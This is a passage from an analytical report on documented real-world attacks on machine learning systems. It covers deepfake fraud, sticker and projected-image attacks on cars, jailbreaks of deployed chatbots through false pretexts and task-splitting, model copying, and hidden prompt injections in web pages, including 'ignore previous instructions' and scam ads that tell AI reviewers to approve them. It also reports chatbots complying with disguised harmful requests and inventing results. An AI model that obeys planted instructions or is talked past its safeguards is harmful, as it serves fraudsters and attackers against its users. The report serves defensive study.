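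Reports of "deepfake fraud" also combine cases in which people were deceived with cases in which machines were. In January 2024, a company in Hong Kong reported losing HK$200 million, about US$26 million, after an employee joined video calls with people posing as senior executives. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) describes 15 transfers, all made because a person was deceived. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* nevertheless cites the case as evidence of the threat to remote identity verification. The loss was more than 200 times the HK$860,000 of loans and purchases in the April 2025 case, so a combined total would hide how little of the money was lost by deceiving machines.

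MITRE's catalogue also includes a face-swap injection attack on the kind of identity check that banks use, but according to SecurityBrief US, iProov's red team carried it out as an exercise.

### Whether criminals exploit the recogniser or its inputs

Criminals mostly fake or alter the documents and video that reach the recogniser. In the Chinese tax fraud, the recogniser correctly matched a video of the victim's face, so even a recogniser that never confused two people would have accepted it. The same is true of the Hong Kong applications in which the scammer's photograph replaced the cardholder's. Better protection in these cases means checking that the video comes from a real camera and that nobody has altered the document.

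Blended faces are the exception, because they also depend on the recogniser's tolerance for differences between two photographs of the same person. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.45 would reject a blend that was 0.5 from each face. It would also reject more genuine customers, particularly those with old passport photographs. The Dutch fraud is the clearest case of this weakness, since the system accepted a man's face as a match for a woman's photograph. Training the recogniser to resist patterned glasses would probably not have prevented that fraud, and it could not have stopped a prepared video of the right person.

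## Driving systems and other machine vision in the physical world

Researchers have made cars misread speed limits, brake for projected pedestrians and steer into the oncoming lane. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using such an attack maliciously on a public road. People have used traffic cones and eggs to interfere with self-driving cars, and drivers have hung weights on the steering wheel to get around their own cars' safety checks.

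### Stickers, tape and lane markings

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment, in which researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They computed the pattern with full access to the classifier and shaped it to resemble graffiti. A pattern that works from one spot can fail from another, so they optimised it over many pictures that varied in distance, angle and brightness. They also favoured colours that a printer could reproduce.

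The researchers then mounted a phone on a car and filmed the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away until they passed it, driving at up to 20 mph. The classifier labelled the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. In stationary tests at 5 to 40 feet, it made the same error every time.

This is level 1 evidence, because the researchers built the classifier themselves. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, whereas a car needs a program called a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. With random cropping, the rate fell to about 70%. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported the finding in its title, but Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool a detector.

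The security company McAfee tested whole cars. Its researchers put four computer-designed stickers on a 35 mph sign, and the cameras in two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85. The cameras still read 85 when the researchers reduced the stickers to a two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3. One car began to accelerate towards 85 mph when the driver engaged cruise control, and the driver braked. A 2020 car with a newer version of the camera did not misread the sign, but McAfee tested it only briefly. The company described the work as "highly academic".

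A lane attack also worked on a whole car. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab stuck three small markers on the ground at an intersection, where a Tesla would take them for the continuation of its right-hand lane line. The car followed them into the oncoming lane. The paper reports no success rate for this demonstration. Hiding a real lane line was much harder, and the researchers managed it only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. They suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and covered lines, which would help it detect faint lanes but perhaps also make it more likely to mistake stickers for a lane line.

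### Projected images and written commands

An attacker can also make a car react to a projected or displayed picture of an object, which Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues call a phantom in *Phantom of the ADAS*. They added a stop sign to a billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The tests took place on closed roads, and one used a 42-inch television in place of the billboard. In another, an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road made the car slow from 18 to 14 mph.

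The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which presumably detected no pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla chose to be "better safe than sorry" and let the car react to objects that only the camera detected. Ignoring such objects would protect the car from phantoms, but the car might then hit a real person the radar missed.

The newest attacks use written commands. Some experimental driving systems decide what the vehicle should do with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put a small robotic vehicle directly in front of another, so the model controlling the second vehicle should have output an instruction to stop. They added a printed sign with a command such as "PROCEED ONWARD" and counted how often the model output an instruction to move forward.

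| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle in front | Sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned a possible collision, then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The attack's success depended mostly on the sign's wording, but also on its colours. In a separate test on street scenes, a sign reading "Proceed" failed in one set of colours and worked in another. Burbano and colleagues found effective combinations of wording and colour by querying the model, and they assumed that the attacker knew the developer's instructions to it. They tested a commercial model on a research vehicle, so the evidence lies between levels 1 and 2.

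Making the model ignore all text would be an unsafe fix, because driving safely requires obeying some signs and ignoring others. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes tests on edited street scenes in which a model told to drive ahead turned right because a roadside advertisement read "TURN RIGHT". The same unprotected model drove past a sign that read "Road Closed".

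The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes black and white stripes that can make a vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is.

### Commercial cars and their memory of signs

Most published sign attacks had been tested on at most one commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three of them on four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. One of the attacks used the method behind Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers.

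They computed patterns using two research models and stuck them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognised both signs, which left five pairs of car and sign, for 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunshine and starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack counted as a success if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

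Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, whereas the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks moved from one model to another. But the two that worked succeeded in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. One used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had a success rate of only 18.9% in the original tests. The method with the highest original success rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

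Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was part of the reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still displayed the sign as if it were there. A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a sign only once as it approaches to display it when it reaches the spot.

This makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car checks for signs n times as it approaches, and an attack works at each check with probability p, independently of the others. Hiding a sign requires success at every check, which has probability pⁿ, while faking one requires only a single success, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten checks, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time per check succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a faking attack that works only 10% of the time per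 check succeeds about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The formula probably understates the chance of hiding a sign, because real checks aren't independent. A sticker that works at 30 metres will usually work at 29. Even so, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the apparent success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less.

Memory can't fully explain the low success rate on real cars, because all six attacks on stop-sign recognition failed against the one car model without it, and the model that two attacks fooled had it. A simpler reason may be that the cars' software differs from the research models Wang and colleagues used to compute the patterns.

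The study is the best level 2 evidence on road signs, but it is small. Wang and colleagues estimate that it represents at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands. They tested what the dashboard displayed, so the results do not show that any car would have driven through a junction.

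### What people have done on public roads

News reports and incident catalogues appear to contain no confirmed malicious use of computed stickers, altered signs, fake lane markings or phantoms against a driving system. MITRE's catalogue includes eight incidents in which someone fooled or corrupted a model, and none involves a vehicle. Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report. The company had an interest in saying so, and it may not have been able to tell whether a customer had been affected.

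Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and add about 4 million a week. If every sticker or phantom attack on them became public, zero public cases would put the 95% upper bound on the attack rate at 3 ÷ 270 million, or one per 90 million miles. If only 1 in 100 became public, the bound would be one per 900,000 miles, or about four attacks a week at the current mileage.

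Other kinds of interference are well documented. In July 2023, activists from Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the hoods of robotaxis in San Francisco, shortly before a vote on expanding the service. The cones blocked the sensors, and the cars shut down with their hazard lights flashing, as Axios' *Robotaxis face their moment of truth* (2023) reports. AFP's *San Francisco's race for robo-taxis cleaves sharp divide over safety* (2023) describes dozens of such stops in one week.

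A man in Denver has thrown eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times since service began there in September 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that he pulls up in front of a car and sets out cones, which Waymo's software treats as marking a closed area. The incidents cost Waymo roughly $2,000 in total. The man's motive is unknown, but his car belongs to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, which competes with Waymo.

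Whether using cones counts as exploiting an adversarial vulnerability is debatable. A cone on the hood is close to plain obstruction, like a blanket over a human driver's windscreen. The cones in Denver are a better candidate for the broad count, because the software recognised them correctly but made the wrong inference from them. A human driver could have moved them, although the man who placed them had also parked in the way, so they may have added little. They had the same effect as the phantom stop sign, stopping a car for no good reason, without requiring a projector.

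Much of the hostility towards robotaxis involves no machine error. In February 2024, for example, a crowd in San Francisco destroyed a Waymo car (Fortune, 2024).

Drivers have more often tricked their own cars. Tesla's Autopilot originally judged whether drivers were paying attention by sensing the slight force of their hands on the steering wheel, and a weight hung on one side of the wheel imitates that force. In June 2018, the US road-safety regulator told the seller of one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. In April 2021, the magazine Consumer Reports used a weighted chain to make a Tesla drive around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat. In December 2022, police in Bavaria followed a Tesla for about 15 minutes while its driver appeared to be asleep, then found a steering-wheel weight in the footwell.

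The Bavarian case would be level 4, but a force sensor with a threshold doesn't necessarily use machine learning, so strictly speaking the case falls outside the count. It still shows that people will defeat a safety check when doing so is cheap and makes their journey easier.

### Hiding cars and aircraft from cameras

Few people gain anything by making a stranger's car misread a sign (a later section covers motive and cost in general). But a person who alters a vehicle to hide it from a camera benefits directly.

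Flock, an American company, sells roadside cameras that read number plates and identify cars by features such as colour and dents. In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota with a patterned wrap past a Flock camera at a hacking conference. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reports that the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as a car. Swearingen had run around 31 million tests to find the pattern. This single public test supports level 2. Carscoops also describes a clear sticker that stops software, but not people, from reading a number plate. Drivers who want to avoid tolls already cover or bend their plates, which works on any camera.

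War gives people a much stronger motive to fool machine vision. In August 2023, satellite photographs showed car tyres covering the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones or disguise their heat. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for computer vision to identify an aircraft. Ukraine had received cruise missiles that compare the view from an infrared camera with a stored picture of the target.

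If Moore is right, this is a level 3 case. There is no public evidence that the tyres ever made a missile miss. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit several bombers that had tyres on them, but people mainly controlled those drones remotely, so the attack did not test whether tyres defeat image matching. A missile may match images with a fixed formula, as PhotoDNA does, in which case the tyres did not fool a machine-learning system.

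The case is still relevant to whether a lack of motive explains the lack of attacks on the roads. Russia was losing bombers, so it had a strong reason to fool a missile's camera, and it apparently tried. This supports the idea that people attack machine vision when they have enough to gain. But Russia used tyres, although researchers had been publishing computed camouflage for years. Computing a pattern would have required a copy of the missile's software or a close substitute, whereas tyres were readily available. A strong motive may therefore be enough to produce an attack, but not a gradient-based one. This is one ambiguous case, though, and a military that had a working computed pattern would keep it secret.

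### What a crash investigation could miss

An attack on a car could easily pass for an ordinary failure. Antipov (2026) reports in *Красные огни мигали, знак «Стоп» был поднят* that a Waymo robotaxi kept driving despite flashing red lights and a raised stop sign. A faulty software fix caused the problem, which affected 2,895 cars. An attack that hid a stop sign would produce the same behaviour, and investigators who know that such faults happen have little reason to look for an attack.

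The physical evidence may also be gone. Nassi and colleagues point out that a phantom leaves nothing at the scene, and an attacker can peel tape off a sign in seconds. Tape left in place may go unnoticed, since many people who saw McAfee's altered sign did not realise that anyone had changed it. Video might not help, because a car that saved one frame per second would have only a 1 in 8 chance of recording a sign that appeared for 125 milliseconds.

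In a car with driver assistance, the driver is responsible for braking and steering, so an investigation may end once investigators establish that the driver was not watching the road. Tesla made a similar argument to Tencent Keen Security Lab, saying that the lane attack was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time.

Repeated attacks would be harder to miss. Tape left on a sign affects every vulnerable car that passes, and a robotaxi company could notice several cars making the same mistake at the same place. Brief attacks on a single car are therefore the most likely to be missing from the record.

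## Jailbreaks and copying of deployed language models

State-backed hackers, weapons developers and ordinary criminals have got past the safeguards of deployed language models. In the published cases they lied about their purpose, split up the task or reworded a refused request, and nobody is known to have used a computed attack. All of them were using the models directly. The next section covers outsiders who plant instructions in content that a model reads. Companies have used some of the same tricks as these users to copy their competitors' models.

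### Tay and shared jailbreak prompts

Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch in March 2016, after users poisoned it with abuse. Users had also found that Tay would repeat text on request, and using this to make it repeat abuse was closer to a jailbreak than to poisoning.

Most chatbots don't learn from conversations as they happen, so a jailbreak usually affects only the conversation in which someone uses it. But other people can copy a prompt that works. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users shared jailbreak prompts on sites such as Reddit. Many of these told the model to play a character with no rules.

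Real adversaries tried the shared prompts too. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes the jailbreak attempts against its Gemini models as basic and based on publicly available prompts. Fortune (2025) reports that one group tried several of these prompts to get code for flooding a website with traffic. In a statement quoted by Anvilogic, Google said such attempts were unsuccessful, so they support only level 3. Some of the adversaries were capable. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that state-sponsored groups from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini by then. The attempts probably failed partly because a company can find public prompts as easily as a hacker can, and train its model to refuse them.

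### Computed suffixes and false pretexts

In 2023, researchers published an automated jailbreak that adds a computed string of nonsense to the end of a request the model would otherwise refuse. The program starts with arbitrary text and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It tests the most promising replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats.

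If the suffix has 20 positions and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 fragments, there are about 1 million possible single replacements at each step. That is too many to test, but the gradients might narrow them to a few hundred. Computing the gradients requires a copy of the model, but a suffix computed on a downloadable substitute sometimes works on a commercial model too.

The companies mention no computed suffixes in their accounts of the misuse cases below. This is better evidence of absence than the lack of computed attacks among phishing pages, because an investigator reading the conversation would easily notice a string of nonsense after a request for malware. Still, the companies publish only selected cases, so attackers may have used suffixes in others.

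Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes people using false pretexts to get around Gemini's refusals. In one case, a group linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini refused to give details. The group then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practise hacking. Gemini responded with information that could help the group exploit the system, and the group began many later requests with the same story.

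An Iranian group told Gemini it was a student finishing a university project. The group also pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the operation.

Google notes that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. Gemini mistakenly treated as true a story it could not check. The case still fits the broad definition of exploitation, because the group invented the story to get an answer that Gemini had refused to give.

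Splitting a harmful task into smaller requests can get past a safeguard that evaluates each request separately. Suppose a filter blocks any request with a harmfulness score above 0.8. A request for a complete spying program might score 0.95, while requests for its ten components might each score 0.2. A filter that evaluated all ten together could catch the user, but it might also block a company building legitimate software from similar components.

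### Cases in which safeguards failed

The table lists the clearest published cases from Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The two earliest date from 2025. The macOS campaign began around December 2025, and the other four come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

| Who | Purpose | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
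| Chinese state-sponsored group | Spying on about 30 organisations | Posed as security testers and split up the work | Broke into a handful of them |
| Group linked to China | Exploiting a compromised system | Posed as a contestant in a hacking competition | Got advice that Gemini had first refused |
| Criminals targeting macOS users | Installing malware | Got chatbots to present a malicious command as a computer fix | Spread password-stealing malware |
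| Weapons developers in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Hid the purpose and split up the work | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Iranian malware developer | Phishing and spying on Iranians | Split up the work | Built phishing pages and spyware |
| Chinese police academy student | Suppressing complaints and dissent | Asked again after a refusal | Got guidance naming 10 citizens to target |
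| Seller of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia | Fake accounts and false allegations | Reworded refused requests | Ran about 1,000 fake accounts, with no evidence of wide reach |

These results came from whole operations, and the jailbreak may have contributed only part of them. The Yemeni developers, for example, already had expertise in their weapons and used Claude in place of software engineers. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. Within hours of the failed test, the developers asked Claude what had gone wrong.

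The spying campaign is the clearest level 5 case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software then divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, which did not see the wider purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, which made the spies' job harder. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long.

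MITRE lists the campaign in one of its catalogues, with the same methods. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the details of how the spies jailbroke Claude come from Anthropic's records.

The macOS campaign probably caused harm too, but the February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* gives no number of victims. The criminals used several chatbots to write realistic instructions for common problems, such as clearing disk space, with a malicious command as the solution. They then advertised links to the shared conversations. To succeed, they had to deceive a person into copying and running the command.

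The other five cases support level 4. In Microsoft's case in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, people also got around a deployed model's safeguards and caused harm. A group let its customers make sexual images of celebrities.

The Iranian developer's case shows why a high refusal rate may not prevent misuse. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work across smaller sessions. Someone who doesn't split up a task can also keep trying, and one success may be enough.

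### Misuse without a jailbreak

Some of the most harmful uses of language models required no jailbreak, because the models did not refuse the requests. Google DeepMind (2024) similarly distinguishes exploiting a generative AI system's capabilities from compromising the system itself.

In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep talking after using up a quota. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character.

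A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes reports on people. Anthropic later banned the account, but the ban did not shut the system down because it runs on models installed in Mali.

It can be hard to tell whether a model was jailbroken or simply complied with an ordinary request. Two Iranian surveillance units got Claude to write much of their software, although it refused explicit requests to profile people. If they asked for components separately to avoid a refusal, that was a jailbreak, but the conversations might look identical if they asked for a web page only because they needed one, which would not be a jailbreak.

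Other adversaries use a model with weaker safeguards. The Russian state-backed group APT28 used malware that queried Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-source Chinese model, for commands to collect documents from Ukrainian victims' computers. A platform served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform automatically sent it to a competitor's model, and its developers tested that Claude would never receive such requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes adversaries who use different models at different stages of their work. A stronger safeguard may therefore reduce one company's count of jailbreaks more than it reduces misuse.

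Some services that criminals advertise as unrestricted models are jailbroken commercial models. The sellers of Xanthorox, for example, described it as a custom AI that ran on its own servers, but Google found that it relied on several commercial products, including Gemini. Classifying it as an unrestricted model because of its advertising would leave a jailbreak out of the count.

### Totals that do not give a rate

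*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, the largest published total. Of these, 560 (67%) used Claude to help develop malware. The share of accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They say better detection may explain part of the rise.

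None of these figures measures jailbreaks. The researchers chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the 832 are neither all the banned accounts nor a random sample of them. They found "defense evasion" in 84% of cases, but the term refers to hiding from security software on victims' computers, not to getting around Claude's safeguards.

Company threat reports are even less suitable for calculating a rate. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel ones it has found. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, contains 10 cases, and its 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, mostly covers scams and influence operations. From 10 published cases, we can infer little about how many the company found and nothing about how many it missed.

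Calculating a success rate for jailbreaks would require knowing how many were attempted and how many worked, including successes the company missed. The number of accounts is also a poor substitute for the number of people. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, while a reseller let more than a dozen unrelated customers use a single account.

A simple count of successful jailbreaks would also treat a prompt that gets a rude joke out of a chatbot as equal in seriousness to one that gets working malware. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks but notes that none has been agreed on.

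In researchers' tests, the total number of jailbreak attempts is known. Palo Alto Networks' *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, for example, describes attempts on 17 products. Such tests are level 2 evidence, as are most tests of safeguards against catastrophic misuse, which a later section covers. They can measure how often a method works when someone tries it, but not how often people try.

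### Copying a model through its outputs

A user with access to a model can also copy it. In 2016, researchers reproduced simple models behind commercial prediction services, including Amazon's, by sending queries and studying the answers.

Suppose a service uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability p. The formula is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. If a user sets every feature to zero and gets a probability of 0.5, then b is ln(1), or 0. If changing the first feature to 1 raises the probability to 0.73, its weight is ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1. Repeating this for each feature gives the remaining weights, so a user could copy a model with 1,000 features in 1,001 queries.

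A large language model has far too many weights for this method, and its answers are text. The usual way to copy one is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The copy can acquire some of the original's abilities, though its weights are different. The stronger model's reasoning, the intermediate text it writes before answering, is the most valuable training material because it shows how to reach an answer. Companies often hide this text or show users only a summary.

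Google reported in February 2026 that it had found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting Gemini's reasoning. It recognised the campaign as it happened and says it protected the reasoning. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of copying Claude, in most cases through fake accounts or intermediaries, and gave figures for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts mentioned |
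|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, roughly 80% of them by Alibaba, but the companies' figures cover different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, over three times as many as Moonshot if Moonshot's figure covers three full months. The numbers of accounts can't be added together because companies sometimes used the same intermediaries.

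The number of exchanges also overstates how much was collected for training. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their models' work. Anthropic says both saved exchanges to train their models, but that Moonshot may have saved only some. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already captured.

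The Next Web reported that on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies similarly accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Reuters, Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July, calling it a standard technique. Reuters also reported that a US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had been catching up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

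The Chinese defence is right that distillation is a legitimate training method, and Anthropic agrees. But the defence does not address the American complaint, which is about distilling models without permission and using fraud to get access to them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, however, and outsiders can't check its figures without its logs.

### Whether copying exploits a vulnerability

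Much distillation does not exploit an adversarial vulnerability. If a developer asks a model a million programming questions and trains another model on the answers, the first model has worked as intended. Google defines distillation attacks as using legitimate access. The developer may have broken a contract, or committed fraud by opening accounts with stolen credit cards, but neither requires the model to make an error.

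Extracting hidden reasoning is different because the system reveals what its safeguards are meant to withhold. Claude normally returns a coded reference to its reasoning, which lets the system look up the full text later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. This fits the report's definition of a jailbreak and supports level 4.

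A company that Anthropic doesn't name tested more than 12,000 requests that used different techniques to extract reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Spammers do similar testing for a good word attack. There is no sign that the company used gradients, so the strict count of gradient-based attacks is still zero. The count would be higher if the researchers' method were defined as copying a model through repeated queries, which they showed in 2016.

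The amount of harm is also disputed. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three generations of its Qwen models, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a copy. It doesn't say how much weaker Qwen would have been otherwise, or how much business Anthropic lost. The harm to Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers is easier to identify, because the companies sent customers' private data, including passwords and surveillance records, to Anthropic without the customers' knowledge. Forwarding the data caused that harm, so it would have occurred even if Claude had revealed none of its reasoning.

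Better safeguards can make copying less rewarding. Zhipu stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, after the model's safeguards interfered. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker. Anthropic has also made Claude summarise its reasoning, so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training. These measures do much less to stop a developer from learning from Claude's ordinary answers, which Anthropic has to show customers.

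## Instructions hidden from people and aimed at language models

People plant instructions for language models in web pages, bug reports, job applications and scientific papers, usually where a human reader won't see them. These are easier to count than jailbreaks, because anyone can search a fixed collection of documents and report how many contain such text. Several research teams did this in 2026. Their scans have the stated totals that company threat reports lack, but they measure attempts, and many of the instructions they found weren't attacks. (The next section covers cases in which an instruction took over an agent in use.)

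### Web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran the largest scan with published counts. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, they searched 1.2 billion web pages from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove pages that only discussed such phrases. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to a model. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million of those searched.

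Those pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts scanned (a host is roughly a website), or about 1 in 87,000. There were more pages than hosts because a site's operator can put the same instruction on every page at once. Two hosts accounted for 1,463 pages containing a command for models to ignore their instructions and tell a story.

Site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that other people post on a large platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in users' comments and similar contributions. This last group, found on 127 pages (about 1 in 9.4 million), is closest to the attack researchers usually describe, in which an outsider plants text on somebody else's page.

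Most of the instructions are meant to disrupt or restrict programs that collect text from websites. Khodayari and colleagues sorted 15,387 instructions, including some from other sources, by purpose, and each could have more than one. Of these, 8,469 were meant to make the model produce rubbish, such as a list of random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop models from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 were meant to make AI visitors reveal themselves. Only 157 contained a destructive command, such as one to delete a database, and 13 were requests for secrets.

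If hidden text on a website fills a company's data-collection program with random numbers, the company would probably call it an attack, while the site's owner might call it ordinary protection. Such text fits the broad definition of exploitation when it works, because the owner wrote it to make someone else's model fail. But a count of such text is weak evidence of how many people are trying to rob the users of AI agents.

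Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by giving 13 models the pages in four formats and asking for summaries, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which lacks the markup that shows which parts are hidden. Rates were between 0.2% and 1.1% in the other three formats, but two of those often made the page too long for a model to process, so some models that appeared to resist the instruction had failed to answer at all.

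Multiplying 8 per million by 1.6% would not give a rate of successful attacks, because the researchers sampled different wordings, so a rare instruction was as likely to be selected as one that appeared on a thousand pages. They also tested only summaries, where a successful instruction might make the model write random numbers, which wastes the user's time but doesn't send money or delete files.

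The scan missed instructions that were in other languages, worded in unfamiliar ways, placed inside images, or shown only to AI visitors. Its count is therefore a lower bound on the number of instructions of every kind. Most of those it counted were not attempts at theft or fraud.

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers also started by searching for known phrases, then had Gemini classify the matches and people check the results. They found many pranks and attempts to promote a business, and some harmless guidance, such as a request to add context to a summary. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and one was evidently a site owner's experiment. Google did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

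The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 to 33, which might easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would not be. The archive's monthly snapshots also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and a larger snapshot will tend to contain more malicious cases.

### Scam pages and an advertising check

Security companies have found a small number of pages with clearly criminal aims. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. The page also contained hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it, along with a claim that a compliance team had already validated it.

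Unit 42 counted 24 attempts on one page of this kind. Some used zero-size text or white text on a white background. Others repeated the command in several languages, or used code to assemble it only after the page had loaded, when an initial security scan might already have finished. The scammer presumably expected most attempts to fail and needed only one to work.

Unit 42 calls this a "bypass" in its heading, but knows of no confirmed success against an advertising checker in use. The case therefore supports level 3. Unit 42 also described 12 other cases, including a page with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal and a personal website with instructions for them to print the word "cabbage" five million times. It reports that 14.2% of the instructions it detected were meant to destroy data, but not how many instructions it detected or how many pages it scanned, so readers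 can't calculate a rate from that share.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two scams that the security company Zscaler found. In one, a fake software documentation page told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave them the address of the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, and told agents to treat the fake site as authoritative.

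Zscaler tried the pages on its own agent with 26 models, and 4 of the models made the payment. Two models classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. The payment result isn't comparable with the 1.6% in the web study, which is a share of trials, not models. Still, a small fee that seems necessary for the agent's task may well be more likely to work than a demand for random numbers.

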